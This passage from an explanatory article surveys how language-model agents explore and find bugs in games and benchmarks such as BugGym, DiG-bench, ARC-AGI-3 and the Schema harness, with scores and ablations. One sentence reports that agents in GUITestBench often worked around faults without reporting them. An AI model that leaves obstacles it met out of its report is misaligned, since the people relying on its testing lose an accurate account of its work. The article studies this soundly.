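| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 31 | 64.6 | 89.3 | 10 |
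| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 26 | 54.2 | 95.9 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 43.8 | 91.7 | 3 |

Precision here counts reports of real bugs as correct even if nobody had planted them. None of Astra's reports were judged false, and one was left undecided. About half of its reports must have been about the 11 unplanted bugs, since the same bug could appear in several quests.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, reported bugs in about half of the web applications that had none. Astra is a newer model, but the task probably helped too, because a quest states what should happen and so supplies much of the oracle.

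The recall figures don't separate bugs that a model never triggered from bugs that it saw but didn't recognise. They also combine functional bugs with design concerns. Because 37 of the 48 bugs were functional, a model could have found 31 without noticing any design concerns.

Design concerns may be harder to find. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten people carried out tasks in two phone apps. The models completed 100% and 97% of the tasks, and the people 88%. But the people revealed 10 points where a user might go wrong, while all the models' runs together revealed only 3. A model that finds its way easily doesn't detect bad signposting. When the researchers asked a model to look for likely trouble spots during the task, it predicted the ones people had found. These are old models, but Buddy's tools could cause the same problem.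 Suppose a quest sends the player north to find a blacksmith who is in the south. A person might wander for ten minutes and get annoyed, but Buddy might come across the blacksmith in a list of nearby characters and carry on without reporting the error.

### Stuck between a cart and a rock

Characters in Dogwood find their way using a navigation mesh, a hidden map of where they can walk. In one run, Buddy got stuck between a cart and a large rock because the mesh didn't match the rock's solid shape. Buddy tried several ways out, eventually freed itself, and went back to its quest.

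A player who only wants to win has no reason to report a fault after getting past it. In GUITestBench, agents often worked around faults like this without mentioning them. Buddy has a separate tool for filing a report, in which it states what it expected, what it observed and whether the problem prevents it from continuing. If it can continue, it files the report and looks for another way, so the workaround doesn't hide the fault. Through Buddy's difficulties, the researchers learned of broken patches in the mesh and repaired them, which also helped because the game's own characters could get stuck there.

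The tool also saves Buddy's position, the state of the quest and the latest screenshot. This should make the bug easier to reproduce afterwards.

If Buddy decides it can't continue, it marks the problem as blocking and the session ends. This gives it an acceptable way to stop without completing the quest, which agents in SWEeper-Bench didn't have.

### How far to trust the scores

With only 48 planted bugs, each recall figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the gap between Astra and Sol could easily be due to chance. The conditions also differed. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest at high reasoning effort, while Luna and Sol had 30 minutes at extra-high effort.

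The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models being tested. It had the list of planted bugs, the game's code and a full record of each run, but it didn't play the game to check. In Huang, Li and colleagues' *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with people 88% of the time about whether browser games worked as intended, and people agreed with each other 91% of the time. Sol's task was probably easier because it could read the code, but if its error rate were anywhere near that judge's 12% disagreement with people, the differences in precision in BugGym would be meaningless. Sol also left out reports of problems that lay only in Buddy's tools, so mistaking a tool failure for a game bug didn't lower Buddy's precision.

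The tools bypass much of what a player uses. Buddy picks a line of dialogue by number, so it would never notice if the button for that line didn't work. Huang and colleagues had models play 20 browser games from the screen, with mouse and keyboard. Given 20 attempts at each level, GPT-5.4 passed 82% of the levels and people passed 92%. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, the models failed mostly where timing mattered or the controls were small.

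The most important fact for judging undirected work is that the quests were assigned. Each quest specified where the agent should start and what it should do, and the session ended when the quest was complete. The reminders to keep going therefore made Buddy finish quests but did not make it keep looking for bugs.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) gave agents 30 small games with 124 known bugs and no quest to complete. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 35.5% of the bugs by exploring as a player and 48.4% when it also had the design documents and the code. Astra is a much newer model and the games are different, so the gap between Opus's 35.5% and Astra's 64.6% doesn't measure the effect of giving an agent a quest. But Opus kept finding more bugs as its limit rose from 50 actions to 500, and the number it found of the hardest ones, which required it to connect events far apart in a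 game, showed no sign of levelling off. An agent that stops when its quest is done would miss many of these harder bugs.

### TITAN and two commercial games

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, an earlier agent that used GPT-4o to test two commercial online games, one with hundreds of thousands of daily players. The researchers gave it 20 quests with bugs the developers had already recorded. TITAN completed 95% of its attempts and found 15 known bugs and four new ones. About 30% of its alarms were false.

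The model in TITAN received much more direction than Buddy did. At each step, TITAN recommended about five actions, based partly on experienced testers' rules, such as to heal or retreat when health is low. After 20 actions without progress, it sent the model a list of likely causes and asked whether the game might have a bug. Without this prompt, TITAN visited 55% of the first game's states, down from 72%, but still completed 90% of its attempts, down from 96%. Removing the part that summarized the game's state lowered completion more, to 72%. GPT-4o evidently relied heavily on others to decide what was worth looking at.

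Eleven of the 15 known bugs that TITAN found were easy to recognise because they were crashes, which a monitoring program detected. BugGym required more judgement from the model, which makes Astra's much higher precision more impressive, although the two studies counted false reports differently.

Three professional testers, who were new to both games, completed every quest but found only three to five of the known bugs (the paper's figures disagree). They took direct routes and visited 27% of the first game's states and 41% of the second's. One of the new bugs was in a quest to defeat six enemies, which sometimes counted as complete after five. The testers defeated all six and saw nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues think the bug appeared because TITAN left the task partway through, for example to gather something, and then returned to it. An agent that is repeatedly reminded of its goal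 might leave tasks partway through less often.

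## Games whose rules must be discovered: DiG-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Dogwood's characters told Buddy what they wanted, and a quest log listed what it still had to do. Other researchers have built games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by trying actions and watching what happens. This is a much purer test of experimenting than a search for bugs, because there is no code to read and no specification to check.

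Research on whether language models can experiment at all started with a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines.

### Two buttons

Suppose a player has 100 presses to divide between two buttons. The left button pays a dollar 60% of the time and the right button 40% of the time, but she doesn't know this. Pressing the button that has done better so far is called exploitation, and pressing the other one to learn more about it is called exploration. Exploring costs money when the other button is worse, but a player who never explores can get stuck on the worse button.

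Suppose she tries each button once. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the left one pays nothing and the right one pays. If she then always presses the button with the higher average, she will press the right one for all 98 remaining turns, because the left one's average stays at zero and the right one's can never fall that low. She will earn about $39 from those presses, whereas the left button would have paid about $59.

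Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, call this a suffix failure. In a game of T rounds:

- Suffix failure from round t = the player never chooses the best option in rounds t to T

A single suffix failure may be bad luck, but a player who has them often is settling on an option too early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a variety of prompts. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a running summary of how often it had tried each option and how much reward each had given. When it received the raw history instead, it didn't explore adequately even with step-by-step reasoning.

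Providing the summary removed part of the player's work. In a bandit problem, two numbers per button are all the player needs to remember, but nobody could reduce an hour of testing a task board to a few averages.

### Weighing results and proposing options

A player can get stuck because she doesn't see the point of trying the neglected button again, or because she has lost track of which button has given better rewards. Harris and Slivkins (2026) studied these two abilities, exploring and exploiting, separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* Both had worked on the 2024 study, and they first published this follow-up in 2025.

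In the exploitation test, a model received the results of pressing each of five buttons the same number of times and had to pick the button with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. The apparent reluctance to explore was therefore probably in part a difficulty with adding up results. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, made no mistakes.

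Newer models still had trouble when the best choice depended on the circumstances. In one puzzle, the model read about the things in a room and chose an action, such as eating the food or leaving, after seeing how much reward each action had brought in the past. GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method that was right only about 70% of the time here. Linear regression assumes straight-line relationships, which this puzzle didn't have.

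The models were more useful for proposing options. Someone choosing a title for a research paper can't try every possibility, so they need a shortlist. Harris and Slivkins had models suggest paper titles, films to recommend and answers to philosophical questions, and an ordinary bandit algorithm could then divide its tries among the suggestions. The models' suggestions were generally much better than those of simpler methods. GPT-4o's test ideas in André and Alves's study were useful in a similar way, with professional testers in place of the algorithm.

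Even in the hardest of these puzzles, the player knows which actions are available and that a higher payment is better. A tester exploring an unfamiliar program often doesn't know what an action will do or whether its result is good.

### Seventy games without instructions

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) puts the player in a position closer to the tester's. The benchmark, released in August, consists of 70 handmade text games. At each step the player sees a short string of characters, usually a single line, and replies with one character. Most of the games have fewer than ten possible actions. Nobody explains what the characters stand for, what the actions do or how to win a level. Each game has between 1 and 16 levels, with limits on the number of steps per level and the number of lives.

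The rules are deliberately unfamiliar. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another borrows from logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, but its knaves become truthful when the knights outnumber them.

Many of the games include a sandbox called creative mode, where experiments don't use up steps or lives. It usually starts from a different position than the main game, so a player can't work out a solution there and copy it.

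In a game called P-21, for example, the player has learned by the third level that activating an "n" builds a bridge. But the barrier on this level, written "vvv", is three characters wide, and the bridge is too short. The player switches to creative mode, experiments, and finds that activating the "n" while standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. By now the level can't be won from the current position in the main game, so the player waits for the steps to run out, loses a life, and starts the level again. The player then carries the "~" to the barrier, stands on the "~", activates the "n" and crosses to the goal, a "g".

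The player's knowledge of bridges was correct but incomplete. The long bridge, like the harder bugs in Afzal and colleagues' experiment, appears only when several conditions combine, and the player has to think of combining them. The player also has to realise that the current attempt has failed and that losing a life is the quickest way forward.

### With and without the rules

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, more than any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and Qwen 3.6 27B, a small model that anyone can download, won 1. Counting a game as won if any model won it, the models together won 57, but only 9 of the 20 in the hardest two of the seven tiers. These totals are not very informative on their own, because Battleday and colleagues aimed for games at the edge of what models could do.

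Their most informative result comes from giving Gemini the rules. They had it play again under the same conditions, but with a short description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, and no strategies or moves. It won 69 of the 70 games and completed 7 of the 8 levels in the other, up from 2 without the rules.

A model can lose a game because it plans badly, forgets what happened earlier or misreads the string of characters. Gemini could still make any of these mistakes after being told the rules and the goal. It just didn't have to discover the rules and the goal itself, so discovering them must have been the main obstacle in nearly all of the 52 games it had lost. Gemini also almost stopped using creative mode, which makes sense if it had been using it to look for the rules.

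The comparison doesn't show how Gemini's attempts at discovery failed. Gemini may have run experiments that revealed little, or it may have run good ones and drawn the wrong conclusions. The comparison also doesn't separate finding the rules from finding the goal, because the description supplied both. Only Gemini was given the description, so Opus 5's 20 defeats could have causes other than failed discovery.

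On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini took an average of 46 steps and people took 49. This comparison leaves out every level that Gemini failed to complete, so it can't show that Gemini experiments as well as people do in general.

### One winner per game

For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt. This shows the games are fair, but it is a demanding standard for a single model. The players included academics and members of puzzle-solving communities. Some played for over an hour without a break, and one wrote of thinking about the puzzles during dinner. Battleday and colleagues used the human attempts only to confirm that people could win, and they give no score for a typical player, who might well have won fewer games than Opus 5 did. The humans' 70 is more comparable with the models' combined 57, since both figures take the best player for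 each game.

Most models played each game only once. Laban and colleagues found that the same model's results can vary widely between runs on the same instructions, so a difference of two or three games between models means little, but the gap between 18 and 69 is far too large to be luck. Some losses were runs that reached their time or spending limit, usually 12 hours or $200. Testing ended on 11 August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models would probably win more games.

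Fuller harnesses made no clear difference. Battleday and colleagues tried five models in fuller harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on the 20 hardest games. In the three cases where they could compare the same model in both kinds of harness, it did no better in the fuller one. On GUITAR-Bench, by contrast, Claude Code greatly raised Opus 5.5's recall. One likely reason is that DiG-bench's basic harness already kept nearly all of the game's history and, where the provider allowed it, the model's own reasoning, so a fuller harness had less to add.

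One of the three was Prime Agent, a product that ran Opus 5 and had recently scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench's hardest games it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness, so a nearly perfect score on one set of games with unexplained rules doesn't guarantee success on another.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its games take place on a 64-by-64 grid of squares in 16 colours. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives only the grid and a set of legal actions at each step. It has to work out which squares form an object, which objects it controls and what completes a level. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover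 that they are guards.

The score measures how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level:

- Level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An agent scores 0% on a level it never completes. It gets 100% overall if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

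To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At launch, critics had objected that the baseline was the second-best first attempt, a much stricter standard. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, so 100% is far above an ordinary player's score.

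Squaring the ratio also makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that completed every level but took ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%, the same as one that completed a few early levels efficiently and then got stuck.

DiG-bench allows extra experiments without penalty within the step limit, but ARC-AGI-3 penalises them, and the model isn't told this. A player who checks a theory twice before relying on it therefore loses marks on ARC-AGI-3, even though that habit would be useful in a tester.

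### From 0.5% to 100%

These are some of the leading scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026. Except where noted below, they come from a set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Model | Month | Standard harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
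| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). By late July, Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026).

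The November scores on the standard harness come from two newsletter posts. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable's 79%, and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. That score is almost certainly from the adapted harness, because it is so far above 79%. The same list has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, so models from three companies had nearly perfect scores by mid-November.

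### Remembering the last move

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted version, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

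The adapted version followed a dispute in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. A tester working this way would have a record of her clicks but no memory of what she had suspected when she made them. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, one to retain the reasoning and one to condense old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every company's models to keep the comparison fair. It now reports both scores.

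Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Extra effort added little to Astra's score with the adapter, and without the adapter even maximum effort left it 37 points below its best. The games were the same, and Astra could work out their rules when it kept its earlier reasoning, so most of the drop on the standard harness must have come from losing that reasoning. Memory doesn't explain all of Astra's performance, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar settings, had reached only 38.3% on the public games two months earlier.

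ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model. The adapted score is the better guide to what an agent would do in practice, because a company that deploys an agent can let it keep its reasoning. But a long investigation may exceed any model's memory, and then the quality of the model's notes matters a great deal. Taking good notes is difficult because a tester has to decide what to record before she knows which details, such as the number on the task board's counter, will turn out to be important.

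Astra's notes were unusually good. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. In one game, it wrote a single-line plan to lengthen one mechanism, shorten a second and then shorten the first again. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, wrote others as it met guards and patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

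Earlier models also had trouble seeing the grid. Battleday and colleagues converted five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model failed to win 52 of the researchers' own games, so the rules of these five must have been fairly easy for it to discover. Five games are a small sample, and the conversion to text may have made the objects easier to pick out. Still, the scores below 1% in March probably had as much to do with vision, memory and the scoring formula as with an inability to experiment.

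### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize had expected that models able to complete the games would still need many more actions than people. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer on the 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report. ARC Prize found that a leading model generally acts about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. Gemini fit this pattern on DiG-bench, where it was about as quick as people on the levels it completed but lost most of the games.

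These results show that language models can learn by experiment. A model that beats hundreds of first-time players at unpublished games, without being told the rules, is forming ideas about the game and testing them.

It is less certain how far this ability extends. Battleday and colleagues suspect that companies now train their models in so many game-like environments that a new short game often resembles something between two familiar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic didn't explain Opus 5's sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3, suggests targeted training as a plausible reason, and reports smaller gains on independent tests. Training on similar games would make success at these games weaker evidence of how a model would investigate something unlike anything in its training. The success would still be real, since human testers also learn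 from programs they have used before.

The games also give the player considerable help. DiG-bench players learn from the instructions that there are rules to discover and that they may need to experiment. Every level has a solution, and finding it brings up the next level. This works as an oracle, because players find out immediately when their idea of the goal is right and stay stuck while it is wrong. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, with "closed-ended mechanics and goals". By contrast, a tester following a charter might work all afternoon without learning whether she has understood what users want.

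GPT-6.2 Astra's reception suggests that this difference matters. Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. According to 凤凰网, Theo Browne, a software developer who tried the model early, called its release OpenAI's worst ever, and a test on one of his large programming projects ran for seven days without progress. He also praised Astra as an excellent reviewer that notices problems other models miss. These are the impressions of a few early users, and a large programming project tests much more than the ability to discover a goal. But a user's wishes are also a hidden goal, and Astra had to work them out without the confirmation that a player gets from reaching a new level.

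## Writing hypotheses as programs: the Schema experiments

A model that works out a game's rule and then forgets it will do about as badly as one that never worked it out, so a failing model may be bad at investigating or only bad at keeping what it finds. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply when the model kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that record-keeping matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes up 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at only about forty grids.

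*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings kept as prose degrade as a model condenses and rewrites them. The paper's harness, also called Schema, has the agent write its theory of the game as a program, so a computer can run it and compare the output with what happened in the game.

### How Schema works

The agent has four operations available and decides when to use each.

1. Hypothesise. The agent writes a program that takes the current situation and a move, and predicts what the agent will see next. It has to decide for itself how to describe the situation, for example which squares make up a key.
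2. Check. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
3. Plan. The agent names a situation it wants to reach, and a search procedure looks for a series of moves that leads there inside the program. This uses up no moves in the real game. The target may be the end of the level, or a position in which the agent can test a doubtful rule.
4. Act. The harness makes the planned moves one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the agent.

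Zeng and colleagues call this approach interactive program induction. Program induction means inferring a program from examples of what it should produce. The approach is interactive because the agent also chooses which examples to collect.

In symbols, the program P and the check are:

- (ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)
- M(P, H) = {i : ôᵢ₊₁ disagrees with oᵢ₊₁}
- P passes if and only if M(P, H) is empty

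At step t, the agent sees oₜ and takes action aₜ, and the program predicts that the agent will see ôₜ₊₁ next. The program stores anything it has to remember in z, such as whether the player has already used up a resource that is now out of view. H is the whole history, and M is the list of moves whose results the program predicts incorrectly. In words, a theory passes only if it correctly predicts every result so far, including whether each move completed or failed the level.

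### Twelve strings of letters

In P-3, one of the DiG-bench games, the player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. The player can try practice strings without losing a life, then takes a quiz and loses a life for each wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra played the third level in Schema.

The game accepted "a", and Astra guessed that accepted strings end in "a". Astra then tried "b", "c", "d", "ab" and "ba", and the game rejected all five. The rejection of "ba" refuted the guess, so Astra required strings to start with "a" as well. The game accepted "aa" and "aba", as the new rule predicted, but it also accepted "ac", which the rule excluded.

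The easiest repair would be to require only that the string start with a. That would explain ac and every other accepted string, but it would fail the check because the game had already rejected ab. Astra instead proposed that a string needs more a's than b's:

| String | Game's answer | Ends in a | Starts and ends in a | Starts with a | More a's than b's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
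| b, c, d | no | no | no | no | no |
| ab | no | no | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| ba | no | yes (wrong) | no | no | no |
| aa, aba | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ac | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | yes | yes |

Astra tested this rule on three more strings, and the game accepted baa, rejected abba and accepted cad, all as predicted. By then the program reproduced all 107 checkable results from this level and the earlier ones. Astra answered all eight quiz questions correctly and went on to win the game, losing one life. In three attempts with the basic harness at the same effort, it got stuck on level 3, 4 or 5.

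A rule can pass the check and still be wrong. "More a's than b's, in a string of at most four letters" also fits all twelve practice strings, and only the quiz shows that it's wrong, because one of the right answers, "bdcaaa", has six letters. Astra also still had to choose which strings to test. It had to think of trying "abba", which has as many b's as a's and so could have shown that the rule was wrong.

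### Three sets of games

Zeng and colleagues first compared Schema with ordinary coding harnesses on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex:

| Model | Coding harness (%) | Schema (%) | Games won in Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 24 |
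| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | 22 |

Fable 5 won 14 games in Claude Code and all 25 in Schema, where it used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. The coding harnesses already let a model run code and keep notes, so those abilities alone don't explain the gains.

On the 21 public DiG-bench games, the benefit depended heavily on how much the model reasoned. These are the average numbers of games that GPT-6 Astra won over three runs:

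| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Zeng and colleagues' headline figure of 100% comes from a single run at maximum effort. Schema more than doubled wins at medium effort but added only about two at maximum effort, so extra reasoning seems to provide much of the same benefit. At medium effort, Schema also cut lives lost in the main run from 96 to 34.

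Lost records are unlikely to explain most of this gap. In tests by Battleday and colleagues, the game history exceeded the model's input limit only 6.1% of the time. They also noticed that Gemini seemed to play worse as its history grew, so a model may use evidence badly even when it has access to it. Schema's check forces the model to take the old evidence into account.

MazeBench is a much longer test of whether findings last. Its three-dimensional world has 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems, and the player has to discover how its lifts, bridges, springs and ice work. Astra, working in Schema, collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 36 hours and 27,819 actions. Among the top 50 human players on the leaderboard, the median was 29 gems and 137 rooms, although the best three collected 80 gems each. Those 50 players took, on average, more than twice as many actions as Astra.

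Astra had collected 23 gems in Codex when the run ended after 20,673 actions, compared with 30 in Schema after the same number of actions. It had visited 95 rooms in each run after 10,000 actions. Over the next 10,000, it visited 38 more rooms in Schema and 18 more in Codex. The difference could be due to Astra gradually losing track of earlier discoveries in Codex, but one run in each harness isn't enough to establish the cause.

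The clearest example of a lasting discovery is how movement on ice works. At around action 2,630, Astra learned that the player slides across ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. It reached another ice maze almost 25,000 actions later, after condensing its conversation at least 35 times. The movement rules in its program still worked unchanged. Astra added the new room's layout, searched for a route and reached the gem in 38 moves, and every prediction was correct.

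After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of Schema that kept its theory in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many gems the prose version collected, so this comparison doesn't show whether the longer notes made the agent play worse.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of Schema matter, Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most moves, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game:

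| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 |
| No check against the history | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4 |

Individual runs show how each part can help. In one game, the player moves and rotates pieces to join their connectors, and one piece grows. The prose version kept revisiting how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions to finish a level that took the full system 279. In another game, an agent without the check changed its program to fix a problem on level 3. The program had correctly predicted all 16 recorded moves on level 1, but after the change it predicted only one correctly. Programmers rerun old tests after every change to catch this kind of mistake.

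A correct theory is also of limited use to an agent that can't plan with it. One agent running without the search began a level of LS20, a game about carrying a symbol to a matching target, with a program that had passed all 252 checks. The agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

The version that didn't stop at wrong predictions did worst. On an early level of LS20, it had learned that yellow stations refill the player's energy, and it assumed that each station could be used again. It planned 43 moves that relied on returning to one of them. The first move contradicted the assumption, because the station vanished when the player left it. The agent made the remaining 42 moves anyway, and the player returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy. The agent corrected its program only after that.

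The model had submitted all 43 moves at once, so it couldn't respond to the evidence until they were finished. Its mistake was to commit to so many moves based on something it had never tested. A human tester sees the screen after every click, but may not be looking at the part that matters. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the main comparison, the full system with the same model averaged about 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this experiment. It finished eight of those games in under 1,000 actions each, so the 2,000-action limit doesn't explain the difference. Removing the check lowered the score by less than 11 points, which is smaller than that difference and so could be chance. But all four reduced versions did worse than the full one, which is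 less likely to be chance.

### Other ways to keep the evidence

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. That they have the ability is hard to dispute, since Fable 5 went from winning 14 games to all 25 without any change to the model. Other studies cast doubt on how much of the harness's benefit comes from having the model write programs.

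Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, set out to test a design of his own that resembled Schema. He compared agents in Codex on the same 25 games. One kept a theory in prose, though it could still write small programs when it wanted to. Another had to keep a complete program of the game, simplify it regularly and check it against the history. These are their scores:

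| Model and effort | Prose (%) | Checked program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | 98.8 |

The agent with a checked program always did better than the prose agent, but it used about two to three times as many tokens, and a stronger model or more reasoning often helped more. A third agent had to keep a program but got no tools for checking it and no prompts to simplify it. It did worse than the prose agent in three of four comparisons, so most of the program's value seems to come from testing and simplifying it. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, and some of the gaps are small.

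His last row is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Zeng and colleagues' conclusion. At maximum effort, Sol scored 62.3% in their Codex runs and 96.0% in his, which didn't require it to write a program of the game. His prose agent had to keep a written description of how the game worked. When it lost a level, his software prompted it to explain the failure and, if it kept struggling, to look for evidence it had missed. The studies differ in other ways too, but asking the model to keep a theory and reconsider it may be enough to get most of Schema's advantage over Codex.

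In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the agent to form its own theory, but gave it a harness that saves every observation and action in a file it can search with code. The file raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points compared with the same coding agent without it. With Fable 5 and a limit of 500 actions, the agent scored 82.1%, against 84.4% for an earlier release of Schema, and used less than a quarter as many tokens. Both figures take the better of two attempts at each game. In their later paper, Zeng and colleagues give one score per game and don't say whether they chose among attempts.

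The agent's own notes added little when it had the full record, probably because it didn't have to guess in advance what to write down. When Fox and colleagues wiped all of GPT-5.5's other files after every turn, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the record, wiping its files lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9%. Access to Python for searching the record raised its score by about 11 points.

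NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved a perfect score on the public games in a harness that has a lasting memory but does not require the model to write a program that models the game. A supervisor watches for lack of progress and suggests other strategies. NVIDIA warns that this was not a controlled experiment.

So the models that failed in simpler harnesses often had the ability to investigate these games, and much of their trouble came from how they kept and rechecked their findings. Several kinds of harness can fix this, but none makes up for a weak model. GPT-5.4 at high effort scored only 39.2% even with a program, a checking tool and repeated prompts to simplify its theory.

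### Does a harness count as direction?

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Schema falls between the two. It contains none of the games' rules and works on three quite different benchmarks, but its designers adapted it to each one's observations and actions.

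Schema also imposes a method of inquiry but doesn't prescribe the steps. It never suggests which square to click, whereas TITAN recommended about five actions at each turn. Schema is closer to how Jonathan Bach managed testers, who had a fixed format for sessions and reports but no script. A manager could tell every tester on every project to write down a prediction before each action, and the testers would still have to decide what to try.

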